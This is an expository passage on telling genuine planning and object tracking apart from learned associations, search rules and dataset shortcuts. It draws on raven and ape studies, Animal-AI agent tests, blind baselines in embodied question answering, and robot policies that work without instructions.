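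The model did worse in three places, where it underestimated how often real ravens chose the stone. Lind suggests that the birds' long experience with people, objects and experiments helped them, while the simulated ravens started with none. This may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the gap. The stone task had only five training trials, so prior reward should have helped least there, and a defender of planning could reasonably cite the gap as evidence.

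The model's second misfit is in the opposite direction from the first. When food was on the tray, simulated ravens almost never chose it over the token, but real ravens did in 15 of 56 trials.

As a control, Mulcahy and Call rewarded new apes for coming back with the right tool, without requiring them to use it. An ape that saves a tool merely because it associates the tool with food should save it here too. The apes returned with a suitable tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Mulcahy and Call took this low number as evidence that the other apes had been planning to use their tools. Lind replies that the tool and the food were less clearly connected in this version and further apart in time, which would also slow learning. Two of the four apes never attempted the problem, so it is hard to conclude anything from the result in either direction.

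Lind judged all of these matches by comparing averages and trends. He did not fit the parameters to each animal or test the model against a simulated planner, and he says exact comparison is difficult without knowing the real animals' starting values.

### The ravens' defence

Kabadayi and Osvath anticipated the objection and offered evidence against it. In their initial test, the birds chose correctly on all eight first trials (four with the stone, four with the token). They argue that habit cannot explain this, because the birds had not yet experienced the consequences of choosing. Random guessing would produce eight correct choices out of eight about once in 65,000 attempts.

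The first trials are good evidence against guessing, but they do little to rule out learned value. This can be checked with a learning model that uses Lind's parameters, starts the stimulus values at zero and leaves out the small penalty he attached to each action. After five rewarded sequences with the stone and five unrewarded tries with each distractor, the model takes the stone on its first test trial about 62% of the time. After 35 sequences with the token, it takes the token about 99% of the time. The chance that four birds that learn this way all choose the stone and four all choose the token is about 14%.

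The ravens did something that Lind's model leaves out. They saved the objects by hiding them, which none had done with these objects before, and then used them in six of the eight first trials. Lind assumed that his animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms. His model explains why an animal would pick the stone from a tray, but it does much less to explain why the animal would look after the stone for 15 minutes.

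The food on the tray tested the ravens' self-control. They took it every time the tray held no stone or token, so they wanted it. In comments reported by Gizmodo, the biologist Alice Auersperg argued that giving up food for the tool shows that the ravens were not just picking an object that had once come with food. But in Lind's model, an object that reliably leads to a large reward can become worth almost as much as the reward. If the stone is worth nearly 6 and the food 2, an animal that takes the more valuable item will appear patient.

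In their most direct argument, Kabadayi and Osvath compare the two tests that had food on the tray. They reason that if the stone had only "an intrinsic value", the ravens should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay. But the ravens chose it in 74% of trials with a 15-minute wait and in all trials with no wait, so they must have taken the delay into account.

This would work if an object's value never changed, but learned values change with every trial. Lind points out that with the wait, the ravens could get food only every second time they chose the right object, while without it they could get food immediately every time. The unrewarded choices lower the object's value, so it settles at a lower level when there is a wait. His simulated ravens, which did not represent time, also improved to nearly perfect scores when the wait was removed. The test without a wait came last, after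 the birds had earned many more rewards. Running the two tests in both orders would have helped separate the effect of the wait from that of practice.

The dispute is partly about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, defined it as making decisions about futures one cannot currently perceive, in areas where one has no natural predisposition. Lind accepts this definition and notes that his model satisfies it. The definition covers both an animal that imagines the apparatus and one that chooses by a stored value, so meeting it does not show which of these the raven does. Lind's model does not plan in the stricter sense used here.

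### Apes, monkeys and an orangutan's hook

For the apes, Scarf and colleagues offer a different defence: associative learning should produce fairly uniform scores, but the apes' scores ranged from 2 to 15 out of 16. That spread is wider than luck would produce if every ape had the same 44% chance of success. But apes that learn by association can still differ in how fast they learn, how much they like the food and how willing they are to carry things. Lind gave all his simulated animals the same parameters, but the theory doesn't require real animals to share them.

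They also report Osvath's argument that an associative learner should get worse over the test, because choosing the tool is never followed immediately by food and so the tool's value should fade. This holds for the version of the model without stimulus values, but in the full model, the ape's later success with the tool restores its value, and scores can rise. In the one-hour trials, the six apes succeeded 19 times in their first eight trials and 23 times in their last eight, a difference too small to support either side.

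Six long-tailed macaques failed all of their 102 trials in a similar test, which suggests that they were not bringing tools back at all. By Scarf and colleagues' chance level of 17%, monkeys that picked and carried objects at random should have succeeded about 17 times. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the macaques would have chosen among tools, although Scarf and colleagues think it counts against the associative account because monkeys are good at associative learning. Similarly, seven of ten chimpanzees trained to use a hook never succeeded in 17 trials. Prior reward alone evidently does not make an ape carry a tool, though it may still affect which tool the ape prefers.

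Mulcahy (2018), who was first author on the ape study, responds in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*. He concedes that the apes in such studies often lost their tools and did nothing to keep them safe, which is odd if they expected to need them. He then describes Riau, a zoo orangutan who used a long, heavy stick to rake in fruit and had begun, without being taught, to wedge it into the mesh of his enclosure between helpings.

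Mulcahy tested whether Riau hung up the stick because he expected to need it again. Riau watched 12 pieces of fruit go into a container. An experimenter then put them within reach of the stick two at a time, waiting a minute after each pair. After the last pair, the experimenter showed Riau that the container was empty. Riau hung up the stick in 59 of the 60 waits with more fruit to come, and in 1 of the 12 after the last pair. In a second experiment, he hung up the heavy stick in all 30 waits with more fruit to come, and in none of the 6 after the last pair. He never hung up a lighter stick, but kept hold of it instead.

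The stick's value cannot explain this difference, because the stick and its history of reward were the same in both cases. This result is therefore stronger on this point than those of the ape and raven studies, but it does not rule out a learned rule tied to the container. A 20-year-old zoo animal has probably learned that an empty container means no more food. Riau also usually walked away after seeing an empty container, which would itself make him drop a heavy stick. The study tested only one animal, with a wait of only a minute.

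### Two objects that both earned rewards

A test can show whether past reward drives the choice by including a second object that has also been rewarded. Dickerson, Ainge and Seed did this in their 2018 vending-machine study. Children could choose the useful square token, a triangular token that had also earned rewards but was useless for this problem, or a third shape that had never earned them anything. Most older children took the square, but four-year-olds chose at chance between the square and the triangle, although they remembered the problem.

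Lind's model reproduces the younger children's result almost exactly. If both tokens have a value of 0.5 and the third object has a value of 0, with β = 5 as before, the model predicts that a child will take each token 48% of the time and the third object 4% of the time. If a second worthless object had replaced the triangular token, the predicted rate for the square token would have been about 86%, and the child would have seemed to be planning.

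This is the best evidence that past reward can affect performance on these tests, since children of an age that usually passes failed once a second object had been associated with a reward. Four-year-olds may still be able to plan. In the University of St Andrews account, Seed suggests that they may find it hard to act for the future when something valuable is in front of them, so a child might foresee the square machine and still reach for the triangle. The older children's success does not prove that they planned, because a conditional association between the square machine and the square token would produce the same result.

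The result also may not apply to apes and ravens, which might solve the task differently from children. But it gives researchers a reason to run the same control on them, and Boeckle and colleagues designed their crow study partly to meet this objection.

### What Lind's result leaves open

Lind concludes that one "cannot rule out" an associative explanation of the two studies. His university, Stockholm University, made a stronger claim in *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, announcing that his study "rejects the idea" that these animals have human-like planning capacities. The simulations cannot support that claim, because they show that an animal without planning could have produced most of the data, and an animal that plans could have produced them too.

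Suppose, for illustration, that a planner takes the right tool 90% of the time, a trained learner 80%, and a guesser with four objects 25%. One correct choice then multiplies the odds of planning over guessing by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, but multiplies the odds of planning over trained learning by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A design in which planners and trained learners both usually succeed will produce weak evidence however many trials it contains.

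That seems the right way to read the ape and raven studies. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) says flatly that the raven report does not demonstrate planning, and he calls for experiments that explicitly test alternative explanations. One can agree with him and still think it quite possible that ravens plan.

Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they cannot learn the answer during the test. This would remove the rewards that followed correct choices in both studies. But the objects would keep the value they gained in training, and the worked example shows that a few training trials may be enough to create that value. The objects on the tray therefore also need similar histories of reward, as the two tokens had.

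### Agents trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take, and many of its methods use updates very close to Lind's. In the field's usual notation, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) in proportion to

r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a).

Here Q is the value of an action, like Lind's v, and V is the value of a state, like his w. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Setting γ = 1 and using the inborn value u as the reward gives Lind's equations.

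A delay between choice and use therefore does little to rule out this shortcut, in software or in ravens. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its full value at the moment of choice, while a distractor that never leads to reward has none. An agent that takes the highest-valued action will pick the key every time, even with a delay of 500 steps. Similarly, the ravens' success after 17 hours shows that they remembered something for that long, but a lasting liking for the stone would be enough to explain it.

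Suppose that the triangular key is correct in 80% of training episodes in the two-room test, and that the agent has no usable memory of room A. If it tries both keys often enough, its value estimates approach 0.8 for the triangular key and 0.2 for the square one, and it then takes the triangular key whatever it saw in room A. An agent that remembers room A can instead learn a separate value for each pairing of keyhole and key. It will then choose correctly for both boxes, using a conditional association that it also learned from reward.

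Testers of software agents have advantages that researchers working with ravens lack. They can log every reward the agent has received for touching each object. They can switch off learning before the test so that the agent does not learn the answer from test trials, although a recurrent agent can still adapt within an episode through its internal state. They can also train a fresh copy for which both keys have earned the same amount of reward, then check whether it scores as well.

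An agent trained by reward may still plan, so its training alone doesn't establish how it chooses its actions. Lind opens his paper with programs that had reached human level at video games by 2015 and beaten masters at Go by 2016, and he presents them all as feats of associative learning. The video-game program chose its moves from learned values, much as his model does. The Go program combined learned values with a tree search that examined possible sequences of future moves before choosing a move, which is planning by the definition used here. Reward training can even lead a network to develop planning without a programmed search.

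## Search rules that find hidden goals without tracking them

In some hidden-goal tests, an experimenter hides a toy or some food, and the agent has to find it instead of choosing a tool for it. To do this by tracking, the agent needs object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when they cannot be perceived, and has to follow where the object is. If the experimenter uses every hiding place equally often, preferring one place will not help. But the agent may still use a search rule, a simple instruction like "go where it was last seen" or "go behind the largest wall", which leads to the object in some layouts but not in others.

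Infants sometimes follow such a rule. A baby who has found a toy at place A several times will often search there again after watching someone hide it at place B. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error. Adults of some animal species make it too (Cornero and Clayton, 2024, *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*). If the experimenter never hid the toy at B, the baby would get a perfect score.

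### Dogs and the moving container

In the 1930s, the psychologist Jean Piaget devised a harder test, the invisible displacement task. An experimenter puts a toy in a small container, moves the container behind one of several boxes, secretly leaves the toy there, and then shows that the container is empty. The subject never sees the toy leave the container, so it has to infer the toy's location from the container's route. Children usually manage this at 18 to 24 months.

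Gagnon and Dore (1993), in *Search behavior of dogs (Canis familiaris) in invisible displacement problems*, reported that dogs could also find a toy that was moved while hidden in a container, although they made more errors than when the toy went behind a screen in full view. They also checked for simpler strategies, including using smell and choosing the box that the container touched last, and found no sign that the dogs relied on them.

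Collier-Baker, Davis and Suddendorf tested 35 dogs in a 2004 study with tighter controls, which included varying the container's final position. Fiset and LeBlanc (2006) recount in *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)* that the dogs found the toy when the container ended up next to the right box and failed when it ended up elsewhere. The researchers in the 2004 study concluded that the dogs were searching next to the thing that had moved. The University of Queensland (2006) reported that 21 two-year-olds passed with the same apparatus wherever the container stood. The only two chimpanzees tested also passed.

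Fiset and LeBlanc repeated the test with Labradors and a row of four boxes, leaving the container at one end of the row. They masked smells with rose water and sounds with white noise, and in half the sessions they hid the experimenter completely behind barriers. They put the toy equally often in the nearest, second, third and farthest box from the container. The ten dogs whose results they analysed beat the 25% expected by chance only when the toy was in the nearest box. When it was in the second or third, they mostly searched the nearest one.

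The experimenter stood behind the two middle boxes. When the dogs could see her, they found the toy in those boxes more often, though still not above chance. They watched the container's whole route in only 81% of these trials. When they looked up at her instead, they failed 93% of the time.

Averaged over all four boxes, the dogs beat 25%, so a researcher who looked only at the average might have concluded that they tracked the toy. The average does show that they used something about the container's route, because a dog that ignored the route would score 25% whichever box it preferred. Perhaps they were weakly drawn to the box the container had just visited, which would have helped most when that box was also the nearest. In this version the container went behind only one box, so a dog that always searched there would have been right every time. To distinguish that rule from an inference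 about the toy, an experimenter has to send the container behind other boxes as well. Collier-Baker and her colleagues did this, and the dogs searched at chance when the last box visited was not the one with the toy.

*Now You See It, Now You Don't* argues that dogs understand an invisible displacement in which the toy stays in its container and the container moves, and that they can remember where the toy went. But a dog can pass that version by watching the container, without thinking about the toy. Following the container is harder when two containers swap places, and *Comparing dogs and great apes in their ability to visually track* (2009) found that dogs had particular difficulty when the containers crossed paths.

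The psychologist Kelly Jaakkola reviewed 40 studies and found only four that guarded against both cues from the experimenter and simple learned rules (described in Wrape and Hammonds, 2019). The animals failed in two of the four, and in a third Jaakkola thought the animal might have sensed the object magnetically. That left one clear success, though other researchers dispute this count. Such controls can be hard to carry out. Cornero and Clayton tried to stop rooks from using the rule "search the cup touched last" by touching other cups at random after hiding the worm, but touching every cup on every trial frightened the birds.

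### Cups, holes and walls in Animal-AI

Programs can also use search rules. In Animal-AI, the simulated arena with blackouts described earlier, an agent in a square room has to collect green and yellow balls before time runs out while avoiding red "death zones". *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs from a 2019 competition. The programs navigated about as well as the children on basic tasks but did significantly worse on object permanence. However, the children played only four object-permanence tasks. The study also had no matching versions in which the goal stayed visible, so a program could have failed because it lost track of the goal or because it could not get up a ramp.

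*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) introduced O-PIAAGETS, a battery of tasks built from the methods psychologists use with children and animals. It contains more than 12,000 tasks, according to a later paper also titled *The Animal-AI Environment*. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three families of these tasks.

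The cup task comes from a test battery for primates. The agent watches the goal fall into one of three walled areas and chooses a ramp to climb. It can't leave the area it enters, so it gets one try. In the grid task, the agent stands on a high ramp and sees the goal drop into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, then has to drop into the same hole.

The chick task copies an experiment on newly hatched chicks. While the agent is frozen in place, the goal rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and ends up behind a wall. Some layouts have a wall on each side and others have only one. In some trials the lights go out while the goal is midway between the two sides. When they come back on, the agent has to infer where the goal is from the direction it was rolling, or from there being only one wall that could hide it.

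Each family has control versions that keep the layout but leave the goal in view. In these versions, the cups have transparent walls or no walls, the holes are shallow, and the goal in the chick task stops in the open.

### Which rule works where

Voudouris and colleagues discuss two rules an agent might use. One is to go where the goal was last seen and continue the search from there, and the other is to go behind the largest wall. The table shows how an agent that can move well should do on its first attempt with each rule.

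| Layout | Go where it was last seen | Go behind the largest wall |
|---|---|---|
| Cups, three equal walls | Succeeds | Guesses among three |
| Grid of holes | Succeeds | No wall to go to |
| Chick, one wall, lights on | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Chick, one wall, blackout | Goes to the middle and guesses a side | Succeeds |
| Chick, two equal walls, lights on | Succeeds | Guesses between two |
| Chick, two equal walls, blackout | Goes to the middle and guesses a side | Guesses between two |
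| Dogs' boxes, toy moved in a container | Goes to the empty container | Guesses among four |

An agent that went where the goal was last seen would get full marks if a tester used only cup and grid tasks, the same score as an agent that tracks the goal. An agent that headed for the largest wall would get full marks if the tester used only chick tasks with one wall. Each rule fails in a family of tasks where the other can succeed, so an agent that relies on just one rule cannot do well in both.

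This works only if the scores are kept separate. Suppose half the trials are cup tasks and half are blackouts with two equal walls. The last-seen rule would score 100% on the cups and 50% on the blackouts, for an average of 75%. That is higher than the children in this study scored on either the cup or the chick tasks.

An agent could also combine the two rules. If it saw the goal disappear into a cup, into a hole or behind a wall, it would go there, and otherwise it would go to the largest wall. Among the Animal-AI layouts in the table, it would fail only on the blackouts with two equal walls. The published scores pool these trials with the easier chick tasks, so they do not show how any agent did on the most informative ones.

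Even there, a third rule would work, which is to keep moving in the direction the goal was rolling. It is debatable whether an agent with all three rules lacks object permanence, since predicting the position of something it cannot see is a large part of tracking. A tester could probe the limits of this prediction by putting a block in the goal's path before the lights go out. An agent that only continues in the same direction will walk on to the wall, while one that represents a moving ball should look beside the block.

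### A heuristic agent as the baseline

Voudouris and colleagues used random agents to measure chance performance. Some alternated between walking a random distance and turning a random angle, and others repeated randomly chosen actions. They also used a hand-coded heuristic agent, which follows simple rules and is known to lack the ability under test. It approaches any goal it can see, turns away from death zones, and goes around a wall that is in front of it. It stores nothing about objects it has seen. They would treat an agent's results as strong evidence of object permanence only if it beat both baselines.

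The trained agents in the table below used one of two learning algorithms, PPO or Dreamer-v3. For each kind of task, the table gives only the best score among these agents.

| Task | Random | Heuristic | Best trained agent | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 34.44% | 98.54% | 80.49% | 98.61% |
| Cup, goal visible | 12.50% | 41.76% | 6.48% | 47.22% |
| Cup, goal hidden | 6.65% | 11.46% | 7.01% | 60.78% |
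| Grid, goal visible | 8.72% | 58.00% | 70.42% | 70.83% |
| Grid, goal hidden | 3.27% | 3.85% | 5.73% | 69.18% |
| Chick, goal visible | 7.15% | 68.38% | 40.58% | 70.83% |
| Chick, goal hidden | 3.08% | 48.57% | 25.40% | 68.18% |

On the hidden chick tasks, random agents passed 3.08%, the heuristic agent 48.57% and the children 68.18%. Random agents score so low because they rarely get anywhere, so almost any agent that can steer would seem to be tracking the goal when compared with them. The heuristic agent reached 71% of the children's score without tracking anything, because it goes round walls and there is often a ball on the other side.

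The scoring may also have helped it. An agent passed if it collected the goal before time ran out, so it could look behind the wrong wall first and still pass. In the goat study described earlier, Vas and her colleagues avoided this by scoring each animal's choice at a line in front of the screens. Voudouris and colleagues recorded the agents' paths, which would show where each one looked first, but left them out of this short paper.

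On the hidden cup and grid tasks, the heuristic agent passed only 11.46% and 3.85%, while the children passed 60.78% and 69.18%. Its cup score is about what it would get by guessing. It passed 41.76% of the cup tasks when it could see the goal, and guessing correctly a third of the time would reduce that to 13.9%. On the chick tasks, the same calculation with two walls gives 34%. The heuristic agent did better than that, as one would expect if some layouts had only one wall and others allowed a second try.

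This agent tests only the shortcuts its programmers gave it. A memoryless network trained on the same tasks might find others. The agent also follows neither rule in the earlier table, so the claim that "go where it was last seen" would do well on the cups rests on reasoning and has not been tested. Testers could hand-code an agent for each rule and see whether it passes the battery.

### The trained agents

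Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) adjusts an agent's behaviour directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of the environment, which it uses to predict future states and their rewards. One might expect Dreamer-v3 to do better with hidden objects, since its model could in principle represent a ball that has gone out of view.

Voudouris and colleagues trained ten agents, one with each algorithm on each of five curricula, and tested them all on 4,202 tasks, 1,830 of which hid the goal. The two right-hand columns give the agents' results on the basic tasks, which involve fetching visible balls, walking round obstacles and making simple choices. The paper reports 240 basic tasks, but its total and percentages both imply 246.

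| Training tasks | Steps | PPO, basic tasks | Dreamer, basic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic only | 2 million | 75.20% | 80.49% |
| 2. Basic and 300 control | 4 million | 34.55% | 9.35% |
| 3. Basic and all control | 8 million | 37.40% | 18.29% |
| 4. Basic, 300 control and 300 hidden | 6 million | 10.57% | 10.98% |
| 5. Basic, all control and 300 hidden | 10 million | 5.28% | 9.76% |

Random agents passed 34.44% of the basic tasks. Six of the ten trained agents did much worse, even though they had all trained on these tasks. Apparently the later training disrupted what they had learned earlier. PPO 5 and Dreamer 5, which had the most training, passed none of the hidden cup or chick tasks. But an agent that cannot reliably fetch a ball in plain view will fail those tasks whether or not it has object permanence.

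The cup results provide little information about any of the trained agents. With the goal visible, none of them passed more than 6.48% of the cup tasks, which is about half the random score, so hiding the goal could not reveal much more. Cup tasks also make up 1,512 of the 1,830 hidden tasks, so an overall score would mostly reflect an obstacle the trained agents could not handle.

The grid task is more informative. Dreamer 3 passed 70.42% of the visible versions, almost the same as the children, so it could evidently see the goal and get into the right hole. When the holes were deep enough to hide the goal, it passed only 5.73%. This is good evidence that Dreamer 3 was not tracking the goal in this task. It had not needed to during training, because the goal stayed in view in every control task and heading for a visible ball was enough. These results don't show whether it could learn to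 track with suitable training. Dreamer 4 trained on some hidden tasks and also passed only 5.73% of the hidden grid tasks, but it passed only 20.83% of the visible ones.

On the chick tasks, Dreamer 3 passed 40.58% with the goal visible and 21.43% with it hidden. The hidden-goal score is well above random and about half the visible-goal score. The heuristic agent, which has no memory, kept an even larger share of its visible-goal score, so tracking isn't necessary to explain Dreamer 3's hidden-goal score.

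The PPO results are even harder to interpret. Voudouris and colleagues do not say whether these agents had any memory, and an agent without memory could not have known which hole the goal fell into. They also ran only one training run for each combination of algorithm and curriculum. A second run might have produced quite different scores, especially since some of these runs went so badly.

### The children and the statistics

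The 30 children, aged four to seven, played with a small hand-held controller. They started with a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks, which they could repeat, then played 38 tasks with hidden goals. Their overall pass rate rose from 67.91% at age four to 85.96% at age seven, although only three children were seven.

The children passed the cup tasks less often when they could see the goal (47.22%) than when they could not (60.78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The visible score comes from a single task in the tutorial, when the children were still learning the controls, so they may have done better on the hidden tasks because of practice. Transparent walls could also have confused them, since a child who sees the ball may push straight towards it. This control therefore does not measure how well the children would have done on the hidden cup tasks if they had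 known where the goal was. The comparison is better for the grid and chick tasks, where the children played two control tasks of each kind and their visible and hidden scores were within three percentage points of each other.

Voudouris and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. They compared ten trained agents, the heuristic agent and the children with the random agents on seven kinds of task, up to 84 comparisons in all. Even if none of the differences were real, a 5% threshold would still produce about four significant results on average. The main findings do not depend on this, because the difference between 48.57% and 3.08% is very large.

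On the hidden grid tasks, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 each beat the random agents at the 5% significance level. Each passed 11 of 192 tasks, compared with about six expected at the random rate and about seven at the heuristic rate. Both agents therefore met the criterion for object permanence, which requires scoring above both baselines, but still failed 94% of the tasks. When both baselines are close to zero, beating them by a few tasks is poor evidence that an agent tracks the hidden goal.

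### Language models in the same arena

These scores are now dated. Voudouris and colleagues published them in 2024, but collected the children's data in early 2023 and used a 2017 version of PPO. Later in 2024, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues put three language models into Animal-AI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models controlled the agent with short written commands to move or turn and could write out their reasoning first.

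Each model attempted 40 tasks from the 2019 competition three times. Four of the tasks tested object permanence and working memory, so each model had 12 attempts at those. The models passed only occasionally, about as often as the best competition programs, and well below children aged six to ten. Giving them a worked example made no clear difference, though Mecattaf and colleagues tried this only on the three easiest levels.

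The models' difficulties with control make it hard to tell how well they tracked anything. Many attempts narrowly missed a ball that was in plain view. Each model also received only one picture after each set of movements, so it could miss the moment when a ball rolled out of sight. To save money, the researchers limited each attempt to 30 sets of commands. However, the record of earlier states stayed in the model's input, so a model that had seen the ball disappear could use that record when choosing where to go.

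Developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Mecattaf and colleagues did not use O-PIAAGETS, but they recommend it for testing object permanence more precisely. O-PIAAGETS would also provide versions with a visible goal, which their four tasks lacked, and these would help distinguish poor steering from poor tracking.

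A current model might do better in such a test partly because of how the tester presents the scene. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that researchers sometimes give an agent information it should have to work out from what it sees. In the chick task, a model could pass by reading a caption such as "the ball rolled behind the left wall", even if it could not follow a ball through a sequence of pictures.

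## Regularities in training data that replace knowledge of the goal

A search rule still uses something the agent saw during the trial, such as where the ball disappeared. An agent that has learned where goals usually are may need even less information from the trial. Suppose a robot has to fetch milk in a house it has never entered. It cannot see the fridge from the hall, and nobody has told it where the fridge is. But every house it trained in had a fridge in the kitchen, so it heads for the kitchen and finds the milk.

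The fridge is well hidden in each trial, but its location is predictable across trials. The same is true of a reward that is usually on the left in a maze, or a tool that one kind of request nearly always needs. Blackouts and pose resets do not block this shortcut, because the agent learned the pattern during training.

Using regularities learned in training is often sensible, and an agent that plans would use them too. But a tester who sees only that the agent went to the right place cannot tell whether it worked from the goal of that particular trial.

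### What the averages are worth

An agent that always gives the most frequent answer is right as often as that answer is correct:

majority score = max_a P(a),

where P(a) is the share of trials in which answer a is correct. If the agent also perceives some context, such as the wording of a question or the type of room, it can learn the most frequent answer for each context. The earlier formula for the best memoryless agent then gives its score, with the context in place of O. The context can be something that no designer would think of as a leak, such as the word "bathtub".

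Suppose a test asks the colour of an object somewhere in a house, and the possible answers are brown, grey and white. Half the questions are about sofas, of which 60% are brown and 40% grey. The other half are about bathtubs, of which 50% are grey and 50% white. Guessing at random gives 33%. Always answering "grey", the most common answer overall, gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 45%. Answering "brown" for sofas and "grey" for bathtubs gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55%. An agent that scores 57% is far above chance but only 2 points above this last rule, so it may have learned almost nothing from looking round the house.

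### Answering questions about a house without entering it

Researchers found this problem in Embodied Question Answering, a task in which an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and must find an object to answer a question about it, such as "What color is the car?" Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, tested agents that received the question but never saw the house. One always gave the most common answer in the data. Another looked up the same question in the training data, or the one that shared the most words with it, and gave the answer that was most often correct for that question.

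The table compares these two with PACMAN and NMC, published agents that moved and looked. The columns show how many steps from the object the agents started.

| Agent | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer overall | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Commonest answer to the nearest question | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| PACMAN, moves and looks | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
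| NMC, moves and looks | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |

The lookup table beat both sighted agents except when they started ten steps from the object. The first baseline scored 17%, so a researcher who had run only that baseline would have concluded that the dataset was sound.

The lookup worked because all but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data. The dataset's designers had removed questions whose answers were too predictable, but for the remaining questions some answers were still more common than others. A slightly more flexible question-only agent, which averaged numerical codes for the words, was right on 53% of colour questions and 52% of questions about which room held an object. It was right on only 9% of questions about what was on or next to something, which were rare in training and had more varied answers.

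The houses contained useful information, since sighted models answered about 56% of questions correctly when Anand and colleagues gave them the last five frames of an ideal route. The navigating agents mostly failed to reach a place where they could see the answer, and the frames they collected may have misled them.

Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, concluded that answer accuracy should not be the only measure. They proposed also measuring how much closer the agent gets to the object, on which a blind agent does no better than random movement. This is useful, but the two behaviours are scored separately, so an agent could walk to the sofa and still answer "brown" only because sofas are usually brown.

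### Agents with one kind of input

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) argued that testers should routinely remove each kind of input in turn. They took the published agents for three tasks and replaced the images, words or both with zeros, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

Their largest gain, 29 points, was on Embodied Question Answering, where an agent given only the question answered 48.8% correctly, against 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. They describe this as a gain over published baselines, but they had to compute this one themselves because the dataset's designers had not provided one for question answering. An agent given only the images still got 44.2%, apparently because it could narrow down the likely answers from the room and its most striking colours. The full model got 64.0%.

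The same method revealed almost no shortcut in the IQUAD V1 dataset, whose designers arranged objects at random to weaken such baselines. A model given only the question scored 41.7%, the same as always choosing the most common answer, and one given only the images scored 43.5%. The full model scored 88.3%. This contrast is good evidence that randomising the scenes works, at least for questions as simple as whether a room contains a mug.

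Their navigation results are harder to interpret. In the Room-to-Room task, an agent follows a written route through photographs of a real home. In homes it had not trained in, the full model reached the target 19.6% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a version without images. An agent that knew only its previous action and which moves were available reached it 17.1% of the time, slightly more than the 16.3% for a script that picked a random direction and walked. Routes in the training data seldom turn left immediately after turning right, and an agent can learn such patterns without images or instructions.

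But the blind agent's advantage disappeared when Thomason and colleagues changed the training. In the first version, the software kept the agent on the correct route regardless of its choices. In the second, the agent followed its own choices and so saw more of each home. The full model then reached 21.8% in new homes, compared with 13.9% for the best agent with one kind of input. A blind baseline that matches the full model may therefore mean only that the full model has learned to use visual input poorly.

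Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, repeated the experiment with a stronger agent. Without vision it succeeded on 38.5% of routes in familiar homes and 41.0% in new ones. With vision it succeeded on 56.1% and 47.5%, so in new homes the images added only 6.5 points.

That blind score may not come from a regularity in the data. A description such as "go outside the dining room and turn left" gives much of the route, and the agent also knew which moves were possible at each point. A blind baseline measures shortcuts only if the tester has removed everything that legitimately identifies the goal. In the two-room test, an agent that skips room A but reads "fetch the key for the triangular lock" is not blind, because the instruction identifies the key.

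### When the scene predicts the instruction

Recent robot policies take camera images and a written instruction as input and learn from recordings of people doing the task. The instruction supplies the goal, so a policy trained without it is a baseline that is blind to the goal. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy and compared it with an ordinary one on two sets of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

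| Tasks | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A robot given no instructions succeeded nearly as often as one with instructions, except on LIBERO-Goal. Lian and colleagues attribute its success to how people collect the training data. An operator usually repeats one task many times in a fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the task is nearly always to open it. LIBERO-Goal uses the same objects in the same places for ten different tasks. There, the robot without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

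Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a very small policy. Removing the instruction cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 95.8% to 9.2% and cost at most 11.2 points on the other three suites. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, removing it slightly *raised* success, from 75.8% to 78.5% in the plainer of two settings. They describe a policy without the goal like this:

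p(action | scene) = Σ_goal p(action | scene, goal) × p(goal | scene).

If the scene makes one goal almost certain, that goal's term dominates the sum, and the policy acts as it would if it were given the goal. If ten goals are equally likely, the policy in effect commits to one at random.

Lian and colleagues add an argument about why an ordinary policy might never learn to use its instructions. Given the scene, the action can carry no more information about the instruction than the scene leaves uncertain:

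I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene).

If a scene always comes with the same instruction during training, the policy gains nothing from reading the instruction, because the scene already determines it. If ten instructions were equally likely for that scene, seeing the scene would leave log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction.

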